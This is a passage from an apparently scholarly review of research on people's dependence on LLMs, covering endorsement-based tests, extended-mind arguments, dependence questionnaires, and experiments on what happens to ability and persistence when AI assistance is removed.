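For some tasks, but not others, users need the skill they lack to check the LLM's work. A person who can no longer plan a meal can still tell whether dinner tastes good. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of young American chatbot users, quotes a programmer who now mostly reviews AI-written code and has noticed their own coding skills starting to fade. This is more worrying, because spotting mistakes in code presumably takes much the same skills as writing it, so the programmer may also be losing the ability to review the AI's work.

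#### Endorsement on reflection

Anthropic applies the endorsement test to its own assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, states that "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it.

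The test concerns what people would endorse if they reflected, so it applies even to those who have never thought about the matter. Askell and colleagues also treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

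A later passage, on information and advice, gives a different test. Askell and colleagues think that people can healthily depend on a source they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to that reliability. Someone could pass the endorsement test but fail this one if they were content to rely on an assistant and would keep trusting it however often it was wrong.

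One objection to the endorsement test is that the habit may have produced the endorsement. Someone who has let an LLM do all their writing for three years may decide, on reflection, that they were always a hopeless writer and that relying on it is therefore sensible. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) argues that habitual offloading can shift people's standard of competence until their own unaided thinking seems inadequate, but it doesn't test this theory. The survey of young Americans gives the theory some indirect support. Participants who described themselves as dependent had more favourable views of AI than the rest and were more inclined to think that much of society would benefit from it, though this may be because people who like AI use it more.

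A habit can shape someone's opinion without discrediting it. A violinist's love of practising comes partly from twenty years of practice, and it is still genuine. The objection is stronger when the habit has hidden something relevant. Someone who thinks they were always hopeless at writing could reread their old letters, or write without the LLM for a fortnight. If they find that they write well and still prefer to use the LLM, their endorsement deserves more weight.

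This remedy doesn't work once a skill is gone. A fortnight without the LLM would only confirm that the person needs it, and they might endorse using it for that reason. We would also have to ask whether they would have accepted the loss if they had known about it at the start. Even their answer wouldn't settle the question, because at the start they couldn't have known how useful they would find the LLM.

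The test often gives a clear answer because people already disapprove of their own reliance. One of the young Americans resorted to chatbots too quickly, even though they knew it would probably be good to do the work themselves. Another felt somewhat dependent on chatbots for coursework and used them "to just get it over with".

### Whether an LLM could be part of its user's mind

Asking how someone would manage without an aid assumes that the aid is separate from them. Clark and Chalmers argue that it may not be. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning the shape in their heads would take about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers conclude that since everyone would call this process thinking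 if it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he carries everywhere. They hold that he already had a belief about where the museum was before he opened the notebook, just as other people do before they search their memories.

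If an LLM could be part of its user's mind in this way, an outage would be more like a temporary brain injury than the loss of a tool. Testing people without the LLM would not show what they can "really" do. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking uses only what people can take everywhere with them. They have some sympathy with it, but reply that an aid only needs to be reliably available when wanted. Brains also stop working properly at times, such as when people are asleep or drunk.

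Clark and Chalmers set four conditions for counting something like Otto's notebook as part of his beliefs. It must be a constant in his life, he must be able to consult it easily, he must accept its contents automatically, and he must have endorsed those contents in the past. LLMs largely meet the first two, since many people carry one on their phone all day and can consult it by typing a sentence.

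The automatic acceptance condition is more problematic. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, people usually accepted even ChatGPT's wrong answers, so many users may well meet this condition. But accepting answers without checking them is also how people overrely on an AI. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote the entries himself. A careful LLM user, who checks each answer before believing it, fails the condition. It would be odd if the LLM were therefore part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's.

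LLMs do worst on the condition of past endorsement because, as Konigsberg pointed out, they produce arguments that their users may never have formed. They meet it more easily when they repeat something the user has told them, such as a list of priorities the user drew up last month.

These conditions apply to beliefs, but the Tetris argument is about the process of thinking. Someone who works out an idea over twenty messages with an LLM may resemble a Tetris player turning a shape, or a Scrabble player rearranging tiles to find a word, another of Clark and Chalmers's examples. Unlike the tiles, though, the LLM can suggest ideas. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for such cases, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the person. Nyholm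 (2023) considers another possibility, that AI doesn't extend people's minds but enables them to behave in "artificially intelligent" ways.

*Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) applies the older view to LLMs and argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" is part of human nature. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Extended Cognitive Hygiene* quotes Clark as writing that people need to become "better estimators of what to trust and when". Such estimating fits poorly with the condition of automatic acceptance, unless people decide beforehand which kinds of question they will trust an LLM to answer.

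Even if an LLM can be part of someone's mind, Konigsberg's question of whether they can think without it still applies. A company could also change or withdraw that part of their mind without asking them. The extended cognition argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that relying on something outside the head is a weakness in itself. It doesn't show that a particular kind of reliance is safe, or that a student who has an LLM write an essay has learned anything. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, also start from extended cognition, but warn that generative AI is likely to replace students' own mental activity.

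### Measuring dependence by questionnaire

The Claude study inferred reliance from what people wrote in their conversations, but researchers can also ask people directly with a questionnaire. One questionnaire, the LLM-D12, has twelve statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six concern *instrumental dependency*, which is dependence on an LLM for tasks and decisions ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"). The other six concern *relationship dependency*, which is dependence on it for company ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). Each half has its own score, so a person who uses an LLM to plan every working day but never confides in it can score high on the first and low on the second.

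The instrumental half covers the five problems unevenly. It has one statement each about feeling less confident without the LLM, feeling uneasy, and turning to it for decisions the person could make alone with some effort. It has none about lost skills or failed attempts to cut down. Two statements, about losing track of time and finding tasks more rewarding with the LLM, could apply to an enthusiast who would cope well without it.

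Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, tested a translation on 387 people, and Tran and colleagues tested a Spanish one on 386. In both countries the answers fell into the two expected groups and were consistent within each, scoring between 0.83 and 0.88 on a measure where 1 is the maximum. The Turkish researchers had to drop a statement about using the LLM solely as a tool, and the same statement fitted worst in Spain. With all twelve statements included, the Spanish version fell short on two of the four usual measures of fit.

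The Spanish researchers accepted only people who used an LLM almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. But the average answer to every statement was below the midpoint, including 2.5 for feeling less confident without it and 2.1 for feeling uneasy. Either most of these people weren't very dependent or the scale doesn't capture their dependence.

Neither study found much connection between dependency and "need for cognition", which is how much people enjoy thinking hard. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues suggest that people may therefore depend on LLMs strategically rather than to avoid thinking. That is possible, but the result would look the same if some people with high dependency scores were avoiding thought and others loved it. Both studies show that people answer the questions consistently, but neither took LLMs away from high scorers to test whether they would cope badly without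 them.

#### The addiction model

Other scales are adapted from the criteria for drug addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, has eleven items based on the DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis. They cover preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, conflict and mood changes. Scales like this focus more on distress and failure to cut down. Tran and colleagues object that they usually combine everything into one score, so someone who uses an LLM heavily to save time at work may get the same result as someone who uses it because they are lonely.

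Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, reject the addiction model. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that research on ChatGPT had not provided it. They compare worry about ChatGPT addiction to earlier moral panics about new technologies and warn that it could lead to unnecessary treatment. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about questionnaires that give a single score for social media use.

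The criticism is convincing for everyday help with work and decisions. A drug user who develops tolerance needs a larger dose to get the same effect, but someone who uses an LLM more each month may just be finding more uses for it. The criticism is less convincing for people whose use has disrupted their lives. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, from the University of British Columbia, describes research presented in 2026 on people whose addictive patterns of chatbot use were affecting their daily lives. Such people may exist even if most heavy users are not like them.

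### What dependent users and onlookers report

Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent, but tended to disagree with the statements on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots", for example, was 2 on a four-point scale, compared with 1 for everyone else.

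Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young people's experience of dependence. The wording may also be partly responsible, because a statement about relying on AI *too much* measures disapproval as well as dependence. People can consider themselves dependent without thinking they rely on AI too much, just as the short-sighted driver wouldn't say she relied too much on her spectacles.

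Users who described themselves as dependent typically turned to chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although some American states require companion chatbots to display a warning after three hours of use. Only five of the dependent users mentioned seeking company, for example by talking to a favourite character.

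Participants said dependence involves constant use, a drive for efficiency, and delegation. Milton and colleagues use "delegation" to mean handing over learning, decisions or emotional work rather than routine tasks. Some of the answers show the five problems quite clearly. One participant felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Another sometimes felt "almost" helpless without one, despite knowing that they could learn new things alone, which sounds like they had lost trust in themselves but kept the ability. A third wondered whether "maybe I don't actually have as many skills as I think". Someone in that position can't tell whether they have lost an ability or only their confidence in it, and they can't find out from a questionnaire.

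Participants also described other people they considered dependent, including one who paused every conversation to look something up with AI and another who couldn't communicate with anybody without first asking a chatbot what to say. Onlookers may notice a change that the user has missed, but they see how often someone asks AI and seldom how well that person would do without it. One participant thought an acquaintance must be struggling because they had asked AI to plan their children's routine, including bedtimes, though parents have long looked up such things in books.

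Farhat's *When AI Thinks for Us* (2026) reports interviews with 45 people who used ChatGPT regularly. Petrova's *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation* (2026) describes them as daily users aged 18 to 25 who lived in France. Many had begun to doubt their own judgement and wanted ChatGPT's approval even for the wording of a simple email. Some felt anxious or paralysed when it was offline. One, who had needed it for a work project, recalled, "It's like my safety net is gone."

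That person may have been dependent, or may have planned the project around a tool that then broke, as could happen with a printer. The interviews are similarly unclear about whether people lost ability. A student who had stopped taking notes and asked ChatGPT for information instead felt that their memory had weakened. But people remember less of what they haven't studied, and the student's memory might be as good as ever if they went back to taking notes.

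Some of the 45 interviewees described nearly the opposite. They gave ChatGPT tedious jobs such as structuring data, used its suggestions as a starting point for their own ideas, and felt more confident as a result. All the interviewees used it daily, so frequency alone can't explain the difference. Farhat spoke to each person only once, so it's unclear whether the confident users will stay confident.

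### Comparing joint and unaided performance

Self-reports can reveal distress and self-doubt, but finding out whether someone has lost an ability requires measuring their performance. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose four measures based on three scores for the same task: the person's score alone (*H*), the AI's score alone (*A*), and their joint score (*J*).

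In one example, an engineer diagnosing a fault is right 70% of the time, an AI 80%, and the two together 92%.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive amplification index: how far the pair beats the better of the two alone | (*J* − the higher of *H* and *A*) ÷ the higher of *H* and *A* | 0.15 |
| Dependency ratio: how large the AI's own score is compared with the joint score | *A* ÷ *J* | 0.87 |
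| Human reliance index: the remainder | 1 − *A* ÷ *J* | 0.13 |
| Human cognitive drift rate: how fast the person's unaided score changes | (later *H* − earlier *H*) ÷ time between tests | Needs a second test |

Di Santi and Florida use *amplification* to mean that the pair does better than either could alone and the person's own ability doesn't decline. *Delegation* means the person hands over more and more of the reasoning and gets worse at the task. It is impossible to tell from the joint score of 92% alone which is happening, so they want designers to improve that score only in ways that keep the drift rate at zero or above.

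The dependency ratio leaves out the person's unaided score, which a measure of dependence needs most, so it doesn't measure dependence in the sense used here. Suppose an expert who is right 92% of the time ignores the AI. The joint score is then 92%, the ratio is still 0.87, and the pair would count as "AI-dominated" under Di Santi and Florida's guide to the ratio, although the AI has contributed nothing. They call the guide heuristic and recommend reading the measures together.

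The drift rate does include it, and comes much closer. It would distinguish the programmer whose skills are fading from one who uses an LLM just as much and stays sharp. Because it covers only ability, it would miss the man who can still write a good letter but won't start one. It also misses the trainee who can't program in January and still can't in December. His drift rate is zero, which Di Santi and Florida would count as a sign of amplification. To see how much less he has learned because of the LLM, we would need to compare him with a similar trainee who learned without one.

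Di Santi and Florida tried out their measures on 1,000 simulated people, all of whom started with some skill. They assumed that people learn about 48 times more slowly when they use AI, and that reliance on AI erodes skill. The simulation can therefore show how the measures behave if AI has these effects, but not whether it has them on real people.

In Di Santi and Florida's simulation, people who always used the AI lost nearly all their skill and did exactly as well as the AI alone. In one version, those who used it half the time scored about 3% below the AI, and those who never used it scored about 27% below. No group beat the AI until the researchers changed the model so that a person's skill could improve on the AI's output. This makes sense, because someone who accepts whatever an AI produces gets the same result whether or not they have kept their skill.

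The drift rate was misleading for people who always used the AI. At the end of the simulation it was −0.0004, almost the same as the 0.0001 for people who used it half the time, presumably because the constant users had very little skill left to lose. Similarly, someone who first tests themselves after years of heavy use might find no further decline and wrongly conclude that the AI had done them no harm.

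## What happens to ability and persistence when the AI is taken away

Someone who tests themselves for the first time after years of using an AI has nothing to compare the result with. Researchers can supply a comparison by giving an AI to some people but not to others, taking it away, and then setting everyone the same task. This is the most direct test of dependence because it measures how people manage without the AI, which questionnaires and usage logs can't do.

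A control group that never had the AI shows roughly how well the AI users would have done if they had never had it. The comparison is fair only if researchers assign the AI at random, because people who choose to use one may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. Both groups also need the same final test, and any rule for dropping people from the results needs to work the same way in both.

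The control group must work without AI, which is hard to ensure online. In a trial run of an experiment on programmers, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) found that 35% of the control group used AI anyway. When they tried again with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of people's screens. Secret AI use during practice can hide a real difference between the groups, and secret use in the final test can make a difference appear when there is none.

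Even a fair comparison doesn't show that anyone has lost an ability, because the AI users may have learned less than the control group without getting any worse, like the trainee who still can't program in December. A test at the start would show whether they got worse.

### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments with the same basic design. Everyone worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the fraction problems and their solutions in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and immediately get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend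 on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers, which the control group had no way to do. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

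This flaw could in principle explain the whole gap between the groups, though the truth is probably less extreme. If the researchers had dropped people from the AI group at the same rate as from the control group, they would have removed about 44 more. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group must have solved about 75%, which is level with the control group.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone started with three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used these to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, then removed it before the final test so that both groups experienced the same disruption.

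With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is still more than chance would easily produce. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could well be due to chance. So the larger and better-designed experiment on fractions supports the claim that people did worse after using AI, but only weakly supports the claim that they gave up more often.

The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American university admissions test. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. In this experiment, the AI group skipped questions clearly more often. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text in that time.

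They treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. This is doubtful, because people who can't see how to solve a problem have more reason to skip it. Skipping also lowers the scores, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. Dividing the problems solved by the problems attempted partly separates ability from persistence. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 71% of the problems they attempted, against 83% for the control group. The figures were 79% and 83% in the second, improved fractions experiment, and 83% and 90% in the reading experiment. So the AI group did somewhat worse even on the problems they attempted, though the gap in the second experiment was only about four points.

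#### Answers, hints and no use at all

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The control group solved 77%.

People chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from their scores that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is harmful. Those who ignored it scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both groups had worked through the same problems unaided. The AI can hardly have caused that, since most of the people who ignored it never sent it a message. They were probably better at fractions or keener to do them. People who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested from the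 start.

These groups didn't differ significantly on the easy problems at the beginning, but three one-step sums can't distinguish someone who is fairly good at fractions from someone who is excellent. Liu and colleagues say the pattern isn't necessarily causal. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get either hints or answers.

The sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. The experiments therefore can't show whether the effect would wear off by the same evening or build up over years of daily use.

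### Learning something new

Most other experiments that take AI away have involved students. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed research on AI in education for Stanford in November 2026. They judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could test cause and effect. Of the 868 papers they had added since their previous review, 201 were experiments or close substitutes. An LLM screened these papers, researchers read 97, and 32 met the standard.

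Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work. But neither use has consistent effects, and the research doesn't yet show whether any gains last.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's maths. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, and a third with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints without giving away the answer.

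KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. Those with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and then did about as well on the test as the textbook group. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that a school looking only at the practice work might have considered both versions a dramatic success.

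The tutoring version avoided the harm but didn't teach students more than their textbooks did. Nor should an AI necessarily always withhold answers. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues on 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The hints in the Turkish study came from teachers, while an AI generated those in the American one, so the quality of the hints may matter as much as whether students have to wait for the answer.

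#### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment tested adults learning a skill for work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this gap as 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes it as nearly two letter grades. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

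The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
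| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The two people with the highest average let the AI write their code, as some low scorers did, but then asked about what it had written. The lowest scorers took the longest. They had the AI write less of their code than some others did, but left it to find the errors. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the scores may partly reflect who was more curious about Trio. Shen and Tamkin had also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which gave them a reason not to stop and learn.

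#### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Staff supervised everyone in person. On a test taken afterward without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher than the control group, which then averaged 50.0%.

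The first of these tests had only five questions, so the 7.2-point lead is about a third of a question per student. Contractor and Reyes report that students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it a week later, but Walker and colleagues, summarizing the same experiment, report no improvement in overall quality.

Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The gains faded for those who had it write for them, but they made up only 9% of AI users, probably about seven people. As with the programmers, students chose how to use the AI, so this is weak evidence that having it write for them made the gains fade.

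The time limit may help explain why these students did better than the Turkish ones. Students with AI worked for about as long as those without it, but spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home, a student who gets an answer quickly can stop working.

Data from an online maths platform suggest that many students do something like this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems in unsupervised assessments fell by about 1.1% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 11.6% in total. It didn't fall in supervised assessments. Walker and colleagues add that students' results on word problems in supervised assessments got worse relative to graph problems.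 Nobody observed the students using AI, but it is hard to think of another reason why they would spend less time only on the problems that are easy to paste, and only in unsupervised assessments.

#### Essays and brain recordings

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions, eighteen with an LLM, eighteen with a search engine and eighteen with neither. The researchers used electrodes on the participants' heads to estimate how strongly signals in different parts of the brain were connected. The connections were weakest in the LLM group, whose members also had trouble quoting from their own essays.

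Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used an LLM wrote without help and those who had worked unaided used one. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former LLM users showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which they interpret as a sign that the users were not fully engaged.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They also object that the statistical methods are unclear and that the original paper is inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. The search-engine group quoted as accurately as the people with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more outside help is always worse for thinking.

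The fourth session also lacked the control group it needed. Participants wrote on topics they had already written about, so testing whether earlier LLM use made a difference required comparing the former LLM users with people who had always worked unaided and were again writing unaided on a familiar topic. But the participants who had always worked unaided were given the LLM for this session. The difficulty with quoting also has a simpler explanation, which is that people can't be expected to remember sentences they didn't write.

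### Skills that people already had

The students and programmers in these experiments were learning something, whereas deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone once had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI in these studies, which isn't an LLM, draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer.

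*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, which is a large drop for patients.

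The study had no control group of doctors who never got the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. The examinations done without the AI may also have been of a different kind once it was available. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

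A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
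|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group's apparent improvement, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

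The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. When researchers measured how the doctors did without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement during the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

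*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who train with AI learn to work without it. It compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. Those trained with AI also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the AI's frequent alerts.

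Although the study included 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors, so one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference. The doctors also weren't assigned at random. Still, the result counts against the assumption that anyone who trains with an AI will be helpless without it.

Results from other jobs are mixed as well. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant but junior ones did not, and another suggesting that customer-support agents learned from AI. Shen and Tamkin cite studies in which the benefit disappeared when the AI was taken away. One of these compares AI to an "exoskeleton", which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

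### Less practice, less effort or a lost skill

People may do worse without an AI because they practised less while they had it, now try less hard, or have lost a skill. All three can produce the same low score.

Less practice explains most of the results well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the control group worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems just before the test, while people who copied the AI's answers didn't get this practice. To find out whether using the AI did any further harm, the researchers could have added a group who spent the same ten minutes watching an unrelated film. If that group had solved about 71% of the final problems, as the people who copied did, copying answers would have been no worse than a short break from fractions.

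Liu and colleagues compared people's final scores with their scores on the easy problems at the start. Scores fell by 11 points among those who mainly asked for answers and rose by one point in the control group. The fall does not necessarily show lost ability, because the final problems were different and only the control group had practised properly in between.

Differences in practice could also explain the programmers' results. The control group ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and the gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding errors. The chess players who could ask for the best move had also gained less skill, rather than losing skill they already had.

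**Less effort** is the most natural explanation for the extra skipping, which was clear in the reading experiment and uncertain in the improved fractions experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have got used to instant answers find unaided work harder to bear. But the participants had nothing to gain by solving the last problems, and some may simply have been annoyed that the assistant was taken away. Paying people for each correct answer in the final test would help to show whether effort was the cause, because if payment closed the gap, they must still have had the ability.

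Data from the maths platform provide some evidence against a general loss of effort. In supervised assessments, students spent as long on word problems as before, relative to graph problems, but did worse on them. It seems they were trying but had learned less.

**Losing an established skill** is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Researchers have to show that people could once do the task and now do it worse even when they try. Most adults learned fractions at school and are unlikely to have forgotten them in a quarter of an hour. Only the colonoscopy studies come close to testing this, and their results conflict. Even the decline in the Polish study may not have been a loss of skill. Doctors used to seeing boxes around polyps may look less carefully when the boxes are gone, and could perhaps correct this within days of noticing it. That would also fit Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion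 that the effect wears off.

Performance can fall when any useful tool is taken away, so a fall after losing access to AI does not by itself show whether people were using it as a tool, outsourcing judgement to it, or dependent on it. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Gardella and colleagues in which 22 programmers worked with either an AI or a human partner and repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Performance fell more after working with the AI, but the AI had raised it in the first place, so there was more room for it to fall.

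### Decisions without a right answer

Nearly all these tasks have right answers, such as the solution to a fractions problem or whether a polyp is an adenoma, which a laboratory can confirm. Essays are less clear-cut, but teachers can grade them. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about whether people who ask an AI "Should I take the job?" become worse at making such decisions themselves.

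Practice may work differently for personal decisions. A student can do thirty fraction problems in an evening and find out at once which answers were wrong. People rarely choose which city to live in, and the choice gives no such feedback. Someone who lets an AI make it misses only one chance to practise, though it may be one of very few. Small judgements, such as whether a friend's message sounds hurt, come up much more often, and a person who leaves them all to an AI could miss hundreds of chances a year.

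Researchers could still test how people reason about a personal decision, though not whether they choose well. For example, they could randomly assign people either an assistant that gives verdicts on personal questions or one that only provides information. After some months, everyone would write about an unfamiliar dilemma without help. Judges who didn't know which assistant each person had used could then assess whether the writer had noticed the important considerations, such as a father's illness, and could explain how much each one mattered.

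Persistence is easier to carry over to personal decisions, because people can give up on a question that has no right answer. A person who puts off replying to an employer because the assistant is down has done something like pressing the skip button. But the delay would be harder to interpret than a skipped fraction problem, where waiting gains nothing, because taking an extra day before moving to another city may be good judgement.

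## How reliance grows by small steps and why users misjudge it

A woman asks an LLM to check the tone of an awkward email to her landlord. It does this well, so the next week she has it check an email to her manager, and a month later she has it write one. By the following winter she is pasting in her sister's messages and asking what they mean and how to answer. Each request saves her some time or worry, and she could defend any of them. But she would have been appalled if someone had told her at the start that within a year she would consult an AI before replying to her sister.

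It seems odd that a series of sensible steps could lead the woman somewhere she would have refused to go. An ancient Greek puzzle has a similar form. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, a heap remains. Repeat this reasoning often enough and you conclude that a single grain is a heap, which is false, although nobody can say which grain made the difference. No particular email turned the woman from someone who used an AI into someone who depended on it, but she would be wrong to conclude from this that she was no more dependent than when she started.

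One reply is to ask how dependent someone is instead of looking for the exact point where dependence begins. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) takes this approach to epistemic autonomy, which is roughly the ability to think for oneself. It argues that people can have more or less of each of several features of this autonomy, such as working things out themselves and trusting others for good reasons. In its example, a nine-year-old and a professional editor both use the writing assistant Grammarly. The child has very little autonomy in using it, while the editor keeps a lot because she is competent to judge its suggestions. Even if "dependent" has no exact boundary, the woman with the emails can compare how many of her replies she worked out herself this month with how many she did a year ago.

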